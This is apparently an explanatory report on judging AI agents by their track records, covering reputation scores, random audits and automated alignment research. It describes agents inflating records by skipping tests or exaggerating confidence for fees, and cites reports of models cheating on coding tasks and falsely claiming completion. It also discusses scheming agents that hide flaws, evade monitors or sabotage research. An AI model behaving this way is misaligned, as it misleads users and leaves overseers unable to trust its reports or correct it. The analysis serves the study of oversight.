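If an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks overall and its success rates across task types have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a separate record for one type becomes more accurate than the overall rate after 16 tasks of that type. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, it takes about 180. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving code tasks. When types differ that much, three scored tasks of each are enough.

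Users can also blend the two rates, giving the separate record a weight of n ÷ (n + k), where k is the threshold from the formula. If k is 16 and an agent has succeeded at 12 of 20 tasks of one type, its 60% rate for that type gets a weight of 20/36 and its overall rate of 80% gets the rest, for a blended estimate of 69%. As more results of that type arrive, the estimate moves towards the type's own rate.

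Blending also guards against false alarms. If an agent succeeds at 80% of every type of task, and a user scores 20 tasks of each of 20 types, there is nearly an even chance that at least one type will show a success rate of 60% or less. Users can limit this problem by defining the types before they see the results. Good definitions group tasks by what makes them hard for the agent, which may differ from the categories people use for human jobs. Task length is a sensible starting point for software, and ratings of what each task demands may work better elsewhere.

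Keeping a precise record for each type of work takes a lot of expert time. Estimating a success rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 scored tasks, or 125 hours if an expert spends half an hour judging each one. The same precision for ten types of work takes about 2,500 tasks and 1,250 hours. It makes sense to put most of that effort into the types where a failure would do the most harm, and to accept blended estimates for the others.

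If an agent has never done a type of work, scoring more of its other work cannot make up for the missing record. In the example where success rates average 80% across types with a standard deviation of 10 points, the rate on a new type could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%, even if the user knew the rates for all the old types exactly. Scoring 50 tasks of the new type would cut that range by more than half, while scoring another 10,000 familiar tasks would not narrow it.

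## Agents that gain from a good record

The calculations so far assume that an agent works in the same way whether or not a good record brings it more business. Fund managers have gained from good records for decades. Investors can't check a manager's judgment trade by trade, so they put more money with managers who have good past returns, and those managers earn more fees. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach (2016), in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, estimated that for the average hedge fund, the future fees that good performance brings in are worth at least 1.4 times as much to the manager as the performance fee and the manager's own stake in the fund combined.

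### How long a good investment record lasts

In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, Carhart (1997) studied US share funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. The top tenth of funds by return in one year beat the bottom tenth by about 8 percentage points the next year. Most of that lead had little to do with skill, since the size and recent price rises of the shares the funds already held explained 4.6 points and differences in costs explained another 1.7. The rest came mainly from the worst funds, which continued to do badly. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth dropped out of it within a year.

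Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, compared funds' real results with thousands of simulated histories in which no manager had any skill. Few funds did well enough to suggest that their managers could earn back their costs. But a manager whose good returns don't last may still be skilled. Berk and Green pointed out in 2004 that investors put more money into funds with good records, and that a large fund is harder to invest well than a small one. A skilled manager's good record can therefore bring later returns down to the average. An AI agent's results could likewise decline if its good record earns it harder tasks.

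Returns are also very noisy. Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Reliably detecting that skill would take about 70 years of returns, using the formula for comparing two forecasters: (2.80 × 6 ÷ 2)².

### Faking a record with a fair bet

Luck is only part of the difficulty, because a manager with no skill can manufacture a good record. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, illustrate this with an imaginary manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by 10% a year. (Foster had earlier shown, with Vohra, how a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything.) Oz proceeds as follows:

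1. He picks an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market.
2. He sells 111 contracts that each pay $1 million if the event happens. At a fair price of $100,000 each, they bring in about $11 million.
3. He puts the whole $111 million into government bonds that yield 4%, so he can pay if he has to.

Each year there is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, about 11% more than the bonds alone would have given. If it does happen, the buyers collect $111 million and the investors are left with the interest. Oz takes the industry's usual fees, 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any gain above the benchmark, so his expected income over five years exceeds $19 million. The fund has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving all five years, in which case nobody finds out what he did.

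The trick works for any target. To multiply a fund of size w by a factor x, the manager sells contracts on an event with probability 1 − 1/x, and the total pot c must cover them:

c = w + (1 − 1/x) × c, so c = x × w

With probability 1/x the manager keeps the whole pot, and otherwise loses it. The average result is exactly w, so the bet is fair and creates no value. If the manager repeats it every year, the chance of an unbroken record is 1/x multiplied by itself once for each year:

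| Yearly gain over the benchmark | Unbroken for 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 11% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Modest records are the easiest to fake. Even the 11% record is weak evidence of skill if impostors are common. Suppose that 10 managers in 100 can really deliver 11% every year and the other 90 copy Oz. After five years, about 63 have perfect records, and only 10 of those, or 16%, are skilled. It would take 49 years of perfect results before an investor could be 95% sure that a manager with such a record was skilled.

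Few real managers are as blatant as Oz, but Foster and Young cite a strategy that works much like his. A fund sells insurance against sharp falls in the stock market, collects premiums in ordinary months, and loses heavily in a crash. The returns of many share-based hedge funds resemble this pattern, though that doesn't prove their managers intend to deceive anyone.

An AI agent can make such a bet without trading options. Suppose a coding agent skips a slow test that would reveal a serious fault in one job out of 200. It has a 61% chance of completing 100 jobs without a serious fault. If it does, its record over those jobs will look better than that of an agent that runs the test, because it finished each job sooner.

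According to *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the journal version of the argument, postponing managers' bonuses or clawing them back after losses does not stop the gaming unless investors can also see a manager's positions and strategy. No pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones on their past returns alone. The 2008 version of *The Hedge Fund Game* adds that penalties for poor results do not solve the problem either. In *Hedge Fund Wizards*, a 2007 newspaper article, Foster and Young proposed that funds register as soon as they open, so that failures stay on file, and that managers tell investors how much they could lose. For an AI agent, the equivalent of inspecting a fund's positions is examining how the agent did the work, which would reveal a skipped test long before the first serious fault.

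### Reputation scores for AI agents

Several research groups have proposed reputation systems for markets in which AI agents hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues describe three kinds of record that could be combined. One is a permanent ledger of the result, cost and punctuality of every task. Another is signed credentials, each certifying a particular skill. The third is a score for how an agent works, including how clear its reasoning is and whether it followed safety rules. Agents with low scores would face compulsory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions.

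The proposal also requires an agent to deposit money as a stake before it starts. The client can challenge the result within a fixed period by depositing a matching sum. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money. Errors that surface after the period ends still lower the agent's score. The paper reports no test of this design.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a separate "card" for each kind of work and gives more weight to results that were checked rigorously. In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate but only 10 security tasks, which automated scanners checked. A newer agent has completed 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of them successful.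 The cards favour the newer agent, although a single overall score would favour the first. That choice is sensible, but with only 30 audits, the 95% range for the newer agent's success rate is about 68% to 94%, which is wide for a $10 million job. Chishti and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure how rigorous a check is.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated labour market in which language models bid for work. Its reputation score is a Beta update that gradually forgets. After each job with quality y, on a scale from 0 to 1, the system revises two running totals:

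r ← λr + y and s ← λs + (1 − y)

reputation = (r + W × a) ÷ (r + s + W)

Here λ is the share of old evidence kept at each update, a is the typical score in the market, and W is the weight given to a as the starting assumption. A newcomer has no evidence, so its reputation is a. In one set of simulations, λ was 0.85 and W was 1. With those values, even an endless history carries no more weight than about seven jobs, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 6.7. If a is 0.5, an agent with a long perfect record has a score of 0.93. One complete failure lowers it to 0.80, and ten more perfect jobs raise it to 0.91.

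A score that soon drops old results suits agents whose underlying model changes often, but a serious failure also soon stops counting against an agent. An AI agent gains more from a good score than a person would, because it can take many jobs at once. When the simulated market had a single type of work, earnings were highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70 (0 means equal shares and 1 means that one agent takes everything). With 64 types of work and a separate reputation for each, the coefficient fell to 0.24.

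### Ways to inflate a score

The simplest way for an agent to inflate its score is to accept only easy tasks, which Tomašev and colleagues list as a weakness of plain ledgers. In the earlier table of ability and difficulty, the weaker agent succeeds on 95% of the easiest tasks. The stronger one succeeds on 98% of those and 73% of harder ones, so its overall rate is 86% if it takes equal numbers of both. A client who compares only the overall rates will hire the weaker agent if that agent has taken only the easiest tasks. Separate cards for each kind of work help only if the tasks on each card are of similar difficulty.

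An agent can also abandon a bad record. Foster and Young note that after a crash Oz can close his fund and open another under a new name. In the simulated labour market, any agent whose reputation has fallen below the score a given to newcomers would gain by starting again. An operator can also run many identities at once and keep those that happen to do well. If each identity succeeds half the time, on average one in 32 will succeed at all of its first five tasks. Giving newcomers low scores or demanding large deposits makes new identities less attractive, but it also keeps out honest newcomers. Chishti and colleagues suggest letting newcomers start with low-risk tasks in a closed test environment, and leave the right balance as an open question.

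The most damaging method is to build a good reputation on small jobs and then betray that trust on one large job. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of agents that answer correctly for a while and then always answer wrongly. The paper's reputation system, Cairn, identified 95% of these agents before the simulation ended, and the rest when it ran for longer. But Cairn's evidence loses half its weight every three days. An exposed agent's bad ratings fade while it gets little work, other agents start using it again, and Cairn has to identify it again.

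Detecting cheating after the fact is enough when every job is small, but it doesn't help a client who loses $10 million on the first wrong answer. A record of a thousand $10 jobs shows only how an agent behaves when it could gain at most $10 by cheating. A prudent client therefore keeps what an agent could gain by cheating on any one job below the combined value of the agent's deposit and future business.

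Rivals can manipulate a score too. In the Cairn simulations, agents that gave every other agent the lowest rating did almost no harm while they were a minority. Once they approached half of all raters, the system wrongly flagged nearly every honest agent.

### The Confidence Game

Many agents report how confident they are in a task, and users rely on these reports to decide whether to delegate it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania, analyses what happens when the agent earns a fee each time the user delegates. In its main example, a finished task is worth 1.00 to the user. She always succeeds if she does it herself, but the effort reduces her gain by 0.50. If she delegates, she pays a fee of 0.10, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. Only the agent knows whether the task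 is easy or hard.

The user is better off delegating when the chance of success exceeds 60%. Delegating an easy task leaves her 0.25 better off than doing it herself, and delegating a hard one leaves her 0.45 worse off. The agent gets its fee either way. Some agents always report honestly, while others report whatever will earn the most fees over two rounds, and the user doesn't know which type she has. She has to delegate to learn whether the agent would succeed.

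Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody would gain by changing their behaviour). If users believed that all agents were honest, they would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report. An agent would then lose nothing by reporting falsely, so a fee-seeking agent would start to do so.

How much such an agent exaggerates depends on its reputation. If the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure, its best policy is to claim high confidence on every task. If a failure would cost it the next fee, it has to weigh the two rounds. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the present round, with 1 − δ on the next. A false claim on a hard task earns δ times the fee now, and has an 85% chance of losing (1 − δ) times the fee later. The false claim always pays when:

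δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), or δ > 0.46

Below that threshold, the agent still makes false claims, but only on some hard tasks. A strong reputation therefore lets a fee-seeking agent exaggerate more.

An agent can also understate its confidence so that the user keeps the task and sees no outcome from the agent. In the model, this benefits the agent only if users think that honest agents are a minority, because otherwise users mostly take low reported confidence as a sign that the task is hard.

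### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so any false report reflected the incentives rather than a mistake about its own ability. In about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of reputation and δ, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and reported easy tasks correctly 98% of the time.

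The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. It claimed high confidence on 72% of hard tasks in cases where an agent seeking only fees would always do so. Its stated expectations explain the difference. When the user was certain to accept a confident report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. It also overestimated how easily its reputation could be damaged. A model that predicted the user's behavior more accurately might exaggerate more.

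A second experiment used real mathematics questions and had the model estimate its own chance of being right. Outside the game it was 82% confident on average and 73% accurate. Inside the game its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as the gap between its average confidence in correct and incorrect answers shrank from 29 percentage points to 14.

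The researchers calculated that if users took the model's reports at face value, they would lose 68% of what they could gain from delegating to honest agents. Even if users knew exactly how the model exaggerates, 71% of this loss would remain. When an agent gives the same report for easy and hard tasks, even sceptical users cannot use the report to tell which tasks are hard.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how able the agents are. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy for a fee-seeking agent. If it reported honestly, the user would gain 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 per round, or 0.40 over two rounds. False claims on 56% of the hard tasks reduce that gain by 0.2 × 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.05 in the first round. In the second round, the researchers assume false claims on every hard task, which reduces it by another 0.09. The total loss is about 35% of the possible gain, close to the 36% in the paper. If only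 20% of tasks are easy, the possible gain falls to 0.10 and the loss rises to 0.56, more than five times the possible gain, so the user would be far better off doing everything herself.

The model never played the second round. The calculation assumes that it would have exaggerated on every hard task in that round, and this assumption accounts for much of the loss. About 66% of the 68% loss arises in the second round. If the model had exaggerated as often as in the first round, the loss would have been about 46%. The calculation also assumes that less able agents exaggerate as often as able ones, although a smaller test found a rate 11 percentage points lower.

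The prompt told the model that it was "strategic" and should maximise its payoff, so the experiment doesn't show what a deployed assistant does without those instructions. Other wordings of the prompt gave rates of false confidence between 62% and 86%, so the 56% is the lowest of the five rates that the researchers compared. The corresponding loss reached 85%. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on users' approval could unintentionally give models a similar motive, but their experiment doesn't test this.

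### When the record contains only delegated work

Selective observation distorts a record even when every agent is honest. In the Confidence Game, an honest agent with 80% easy tasks would succeed on 71% of all its tasks, and one with 20% easy tasks would succeed on 29%. But users delegate only the tasks that an honest agent calls easy, and both agents succeed on 85% of those, so their records of success are identical. The agents visibly differ only in how often they report high confidence, which a dishonest agent can copy without penalty.

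The Cairn simulations show how a cautious user can make the problem worse. Chard and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which agent to use, and measured how well the system then identified agents that always answered wrongly. They used a measure called F1, which is 1 when the system flags every bad agent and no good ones, and close to 0 when detection fails. Choosing agents at random gave an F1 of 1.00, favouring those with higher scores gave 0.94, and using only agents above a minimum score and confidence level gave 0.07. Once an agent fell below either minimum, nobody used it, so nobody collected the evidence needed to tell whether it was bad.

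The remedy in both cases is to delegate some work that the user would otherwise withhold because of the record. A user might delegate a small random share of the tasks on which an agent reports low confidence, or occasionally send low-stakes jobs to agents with poor scores. Each such job carries an expected loss, 0.45 for a hard task in the Confidence Game, so it makes sense to choose jobs where that loss is small. Because the user picks them at random, the agent can't keep its expected failures out of the record by reporting low confidence to avoid the work.

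### Deterring cheats with random checks

A user who can't make an agent honest can still make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that cheating on a task gains the agent g, that the user checks a random share p of tasks, and that a check always exposes cheating and leads to a penalty L. Cheating doesn't pay on average when:

p × L > g, or p > g ÷ L

If a shortcut gains an agent 10 and the penalty for being caught is 200, checking just over 5% of tasks is enough to deter it. This takes far less work than estimating a success rate precisely, and it requires no past record. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, physicians will eventually check 5–10% of cases. By this rule, those checks would deter a shortcut only if the penalty were at least 10 to 20 times what the shortcut saves.

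When checks are unreliable, the user has to check a considerably larger share of tasks. The average reviewer in the adverse-event study recognised 65% of true failures and wrongly faulted 18% of good work. With such a reviewer, cheating raises the chance that a check leads to a penalty by only 47 percentage points. The share of tasks checked, p, must then exceed 10 ÷ (200 × 0.47), or about 11%. At that rate, honest agents would also lose an average of almost 4 per task to undeserved penalties, which could drive some of them away.

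By the same rule, a fixed penalty can't prevent a single large betrayal. If one task offers a gain of 150, the user has to check such tasks more than 75% of the time. If the gain exceeds 200, even certain detection is not enough. The share of checks should therefore rise with the stakes of the task, however good the agent's record is. The agent must also be unable to predict which tasks the user will check, because p is zero for any task it knows won't be checked.

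When users can see outcomes, tying an agent's pay to them can discourage exaggeration. In the Confidence Game, the user sees the result of every task she delegates, and the agent exaggerates partly because it gets paid even when it fails. Suppose it earned its fee only on success and paid a fine k for failing after a confident report. A false claim on a hard task would then bring an average of 0.15 × 0.10 − 0.85 × k, which is negative for any fine above 0.018, less than a fifth of the fee. An honest claim on an easy task would still be well worth making. Similarly, agents in the simulated labour market invested more in their skills when their pay depended on the quality of their work. But this solution needs outcomes that arrive soon and can be trusted, which much of the work in question lacks.

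### How checking can fall as trust grows

Random checks cost money, so an employer will want to make fewer of them as an agent proves reliable. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), a theoretical paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, works out how an employer should reduce checks. One of its examples is a visa officer who must put effort into studying each application and may be biased towards one answer, such as approval. The officer's wage is fixed, but the immigration authority can lighten the officer's workload, fire the officer or pay to audit a decision.

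The best policy changes over time. At first the authority audits both approvals and refusals, because its main worry is that the officer isn't reading the files. An officer caught cheating loses the job, while each audit that finds proper work makes future audits less likely. Later the authority audits only the decisions that the officer is biased towards, because only those might reflect bias.

For an unbiased officer, this policy relies on the same deterrence rule as before. The chance of an audit, multiplied by the value of the job the officer would lose, must be at least as large as the effort that cheating would save. If the effort saved is worth 10 and the job is worth 200, the authority must audit 5% of decisions. If the officer has earned the promise of a lighter workload, which raises the job's value to 250, 4% is enough. The promise reduces the audits needed at every step on the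 way to the reward, so in the model a lighter workload is always worth offering eventually, however few resources an audit takes.

A strongly biased officer gets harsher treatment. A long run of unaudited decisions in the direction the officer favours can lead to dismissal, even if every decision was correct. The risk of dismissal encourages the officer to give the less favoured answer when the evidence supports it, and it reduces the need for audits.

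The authority in this model assumes throughout that the officer would cheat if they stood to gain. It audits less only because the officer has more to lose, not because it has learned anything about the officer's character. A track record normally justifies fewer checks because it is evidence of skill or honesty. The difference matters for AI agents because it is unclear what they have to lose.

### What a penalty means for an AI

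The promise of a lighter workload or the threat of dismissal does not obviously motivate software. The proposals for agent markets therefore place the financial penalty on whoever puts up the deposit, which will usually be the company that operates the agent. This gives the company a reason to test the agent, monitor it and stop it from taking shortcuts. The penalty works like any other business liability, provided that the company can't escape it by relaunching the same model under a new name. The company can't correct a fault it doesn't know about, though the penalty may make it look harder for faults.

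Incentives described in a prompt can also change what a model does. In the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b made false claims more often when the instructions put most of the weight on the current round than when the future counted for more. Among the agents that users trusted, the difference was 12 to 16 percentage points. But the game was short and its payoffs were only stated, so this is weak evidence that a deployed agent would respond to the prospect of losing future work. Developers also replace models within months, so an agent may have little future work to lose. An agent that did care about future work would then have more reason to cheat as its replacement approached.

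Training can penalise cheating more directly. If developers check a random share of a model's work during training and heavily penalise any cheating they find, honest work earns a higher average reward under the same condition, p × L > g. The penalty works by changing the model, whether or not the model fears it. This approach has the same weak points as before. A model could learn to recognise the tasks that developers check and behave well only on those, and reviewers who reward work that merely looks careful would train the model to produce more of it. A model with hidden aims, a particular concern when AI does alignment research, might also accept a penalty for something it valued more.

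An employer can reasonably audit a visa officer less once the officer has a valuable job to lose. This reason largely doesn't apply to an AI agent if no operator has money at stake, so only the evidence in the agent's record can justify checking it less.

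## Trusting AI alignment research that people cannot check

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out whether the systems do. A leading proposal is to hand more and more of this research to AI agents. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a plan in which today's agents and human researchers gather evidence about whether the next model is safe. If the evidence is good enough, developers deploy that model and use it to help assess the one after it, and so on.

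The most important product of this research is an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. Developers can't safely wait to see whether the estimate is right, because the outcome could be a catastrophe. As the research becomes harder to follow, experts may not be able to judge it either. People would then be trusting the agents' conclusions because of their track record on work that people could check.

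### When single mistakes do little harm

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the most favourable case in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. For example, if agents clean up experimental data, reviewers can score a random sample of the work and developers can retrain the agents on those scores, so mistakes become rarer. When an unfamiliar kind of data arrives, the agents do badly for a while and then adapt, so nobody has to foresee the difficult cases.

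Christiano compares the real system with an ideal one that always acts as its developers would want. Let ρ be the largest loss that a single decision can cause, k the delay before developers can retrain on a result (counted in decisions), and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, relative to the ideal system, within a constant multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

If ρ is $100, k is 10 and the constant is 1, the limit after 100 decisions is $10,000. That is $100 per decision, which guarantees nothing. After a million decisions the limit is $1 million, or $1 per decision.

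Christiano justifies the goal by splitting the total loss into one part for each decision. Each part is how much worse the outcome is when the real system makes that decision instead of the ideal one, assuming ideal behaviour from then on. A system that learns to choose nearly as well as the ideal one on average will therefore keep the total loss small. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple learning problems. Neural networks don't meet the conditions of those proofs, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly.

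The argument assumes the scores are right. Christiano warns that even a low-stakes world could deteriorate in many small ways if people didn't understand what the AI systems were doing.

### Where an irreversible error breaks the argument

Suppose that one decision could let an AI system seize control of its own training. The sum of losses is still correct, but ρ is as large as everything at stake, so the limit allows the loss of everything. Good average performance no longer implies a small total loss. An agent that makes one such error in a million decisions has an excellent average, but nobody can retrain it after that error.

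Most alignment research looks low-stakes from day to day, since a faulty experiment usually wastes only some time and computing power. But the results of many experiments feed into a few decisions about whether to deploy a new model. An error that would have been easy to correct early on has more serious consequences if it is still in the evidence when the company makes one of these decisions.

### Judging the research or its source

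Developers who can't rely on correcting errors later need reasons to trust a conclusion before they act on it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines the agent that produced it and how developers made that agent. A track record is evidence about the process. Carlsmith expects any real evaluation to use both kinds.

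People can evaluate outputs by reading them unaided or by using help from other AI systems, which is called scalable oversight. The limits of this help are unclear. For example, Carlsmith doubts that it would let average online crowd workers judge new research in string theory.

To evaluate the process behind the agents' research, researchers can study how agents generalize from tasks that people grade accurately to tasks that they grade poorly. They can run behavioural experiments or examine the models' internals. Carlsmith thinks that behavioural experiments could be extremely powerful even without much understanding of the internals, provided that the agents aren't scheming.

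The need for process evidence depends on the kind of research. Some work is easy to judge because it aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments can contradict a hypothesis. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, where people have to rely mainly on thinking an argument through, as they do in philosophy and long-range futurism. People have a much poorer record of reaching agreement in those fields.

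Carlsmith therefore wants to automate the experimental work first and use it to test ways of evaluating the rest. This order is sensible because the agents would do a lot of useful work while people could still score it. But a good record at running experiments is weak evidence of skill at conceptual arguments, for the same reason that a record on familiar tasks leaves a wide range of possible success rates on a new type of task.

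### Clymer's plan to hand over in small steps

In February 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued that people in the field should aim to replace themselves safely with AI agents and leave the alignment of superintelligence to those agents. Clymer expects human oversight to gradually lose its value in any case. If agents completed 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, or about 20 years of one person's work, the human overseeing them would approve the results without really checking them.

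By Clymer's standard, handing over to AI agents improves safety if they are at least as capable and trustworthy as the human experts they replace. Tests much like those for human employees can establish capability. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because an agent's behaviour in tests must be representative of its behaviour in deployment in every way that matters for safety.

Developers might hand over work that would take humans years, and no test can last that long. Clymer therefore proposes moving to harder work gradually. Developers test the agents on work similar to their first unsupervised tasks, and the agents then devise harder tests for one another as the work becomes more difficult. Errors could build up along the way, but the agents might find and repair them if they are small enough. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a gentle push but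 is knocked out by a hard one. He says he doesn't know whether real systems behave like this.

Flaws are much less likely to build up over successive handovers if each generation of agents can repair those it inherits. Suppose each handover has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw. Without repair, the chance of a flaw after 20 handovers is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If each generation also has a 50% chance of repairing any flaw it inherits, the chance of a flaw levels off at about 2%. But an agent with hidden aims has a reason to leave its own flaw in place, so small steps offer much less protection against scheming than against honest mistakes.

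Clymer proposes other defences, including agents that monitor one another, incentives (with the weaknesses already described for agents that gain from a good record) and human inspection of the agents' logs. Random inspection alone would rarely catch sabotage. In Clymer's example, the agents complete a million tasks in 100 days. If one task were sabotaged, reviewers who read 1,000 at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of seeing it. Clymer would therefore also use automated monitors to direct people to suspicious passages, and would test the monitors by planting sabotage. This test measures how well the monitors detect the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought of.

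### The objections of Yudkowsky and Habryka

In the discussion below Clymer's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies' safety plans, asked what simple principle would make the agents' advice trustworthy if people can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones. Developers can often train a model to solve a problem if they can verify the solutions, but otherwise training favours answers that exploit the reviewers' weaknesses. He gave the example of a charitable funder that expected human-level AI around 2050 (others pointed out that this was a median estimate). If its judges kept giving prizes to reassuring essays, an AI trained on their choices would learn to reassure them.

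Clymer agreed that training agents to repeat people's current opinions would fail. He suggested training them to imitate how good researchers improve their opinions over time. A faithful simulation of Yudkowsky working for three months could help build and check one of him working for six months, and so on up to decades. Yudkowsky replied that any system trained to imitate him successfully would become dangerous, in which case the plan would fail at the first step. Clymer accepted that this might happen by default, and said preventing it was most of the work left for people.

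When another participant pressed him, Clymer said he didn't expect developers to use this exact scheme. He expected them to train agents mainly on tasks with checkable answers, with some later training on work that is harder to judge. Developers would check whether an agent that isn't scheming changes its mind in response to evidence as the most reasonable people would. This may be easier than judging its conclusions, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because judges who prefer reassuring essays may also find it reasonable when an agent changes its mind in a reassuring direction.

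Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the discussion took place, asked what developers would do when they caught an agent scheming. He expected the first agents of this kind to scheme, and thought that training them to stop would mainly make them better at hiding it. The warning signs would disappear whether the agents had stopped scheming or learned to hide it, so developers couldn't tell whether they had made progress. Clymer proposed using one detection method to check whether training against another had worked. He agreed that this would be tricky and require constant suspicion.

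Another participant suggested that developers discard any model caught scheming and train a new one in a different way, using the detector only to accept or reject models. Suppose that half of new models scheme, and that the detector flags 90% of schemers and no honest models. If developers discard the flagged models, about 9% of the models they accept will be schemers. If they instead train flagged models until the detector stops flagging them, and this only hides the scheming, half of the accepted models will be schemers. But if 90% of new models scheme, which is closer to Habryka's expectation, 47% of accepted models will be schemers even when developers discard every flagged model. Discarding flagged models is the better policy, but it makes the result safe only if honest models are fairly common among new models or the detector is extremely good.

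### Why the agents' errors may go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could fail even if no agent schemes. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans misjudge systematically. One such task is deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in the real world. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in a test.

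Scientists in other fields also misjudge evidence. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory showed that they were wrong. In alignment, however, a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, so the case against automation depends on whether agents' errors are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think they are. Agents produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. They also make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which few human researchers would do.

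Training for human approval adds a further problem because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training eliminates exactly the 50 errors they catch, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain, and the same reviewers will find only about 9 of them. The number of errors found will have fallen by 82% when the actual number has fallen by half, so the agent's record of expert verdicts would greatly exaggerate its improvement.

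The paper's evidence from current models concerns cruder faults. It cites company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such tasks in 29% of samples. These rates show that models can misreport their work when they can't do what they were asked, but not how often agents would make subtle errors in alignment research, which nobody has measured.

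### Many favourable results that share one assumption

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper triples the odds against scheming. If the papers are independent, together they multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.002%.

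Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong after the results are taken into account, and the papers provide no evidence if it is wrong, the probability of scheming is about 0.1 × 50%, or 5%. That is roughly 3,000 times the first estimate, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. The effective sample size is much smaller than the number of results, as with repeated forecasts of one hurricane.

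Papers can share errors because agents built on the same model share training data and habits of reasoning, human reviewers share biases, and researchers in one field share methods. Some of these links are obvious and others unknown, and they can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once. Relying on a few key papers would make it simpler to calculate how much to trust the research as a whole, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust its selection.

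### Possible remedies

Because reviewers' approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents to do them well. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can score, such as predicting the results of experiments, and rely on the skill carrying over. But nobody can measure how well it carries over without being able to score the harder task. An agent that learns to predict the results of honesty tests has learned about honesty only if the tests measure honesty.

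The alternative is scalable oversight, which often breaks a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person may need to judge only the point that decides the dispute. But some of the smaller questions are still hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Existing methods also have no satisfactory way to combine answers that are uncertain and related to each other.

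Researchers can test both approaches on questions whose answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge, and measuring how much each oversight method helps. They also suggest testing agents on research problems that people solved after the cutoff date of the agents' training data. In another proposed experiment, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them.

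Such experiments would give agents a scored record on work much closer to alignment research than ordinary programming tasks are. They could also show that a method doesn't work before anyone relies on it. Success would be harder to interpret, because a method that helps novices match today's experts might not help experts judge work that nobody understands.

### Agents that behave well only when scored

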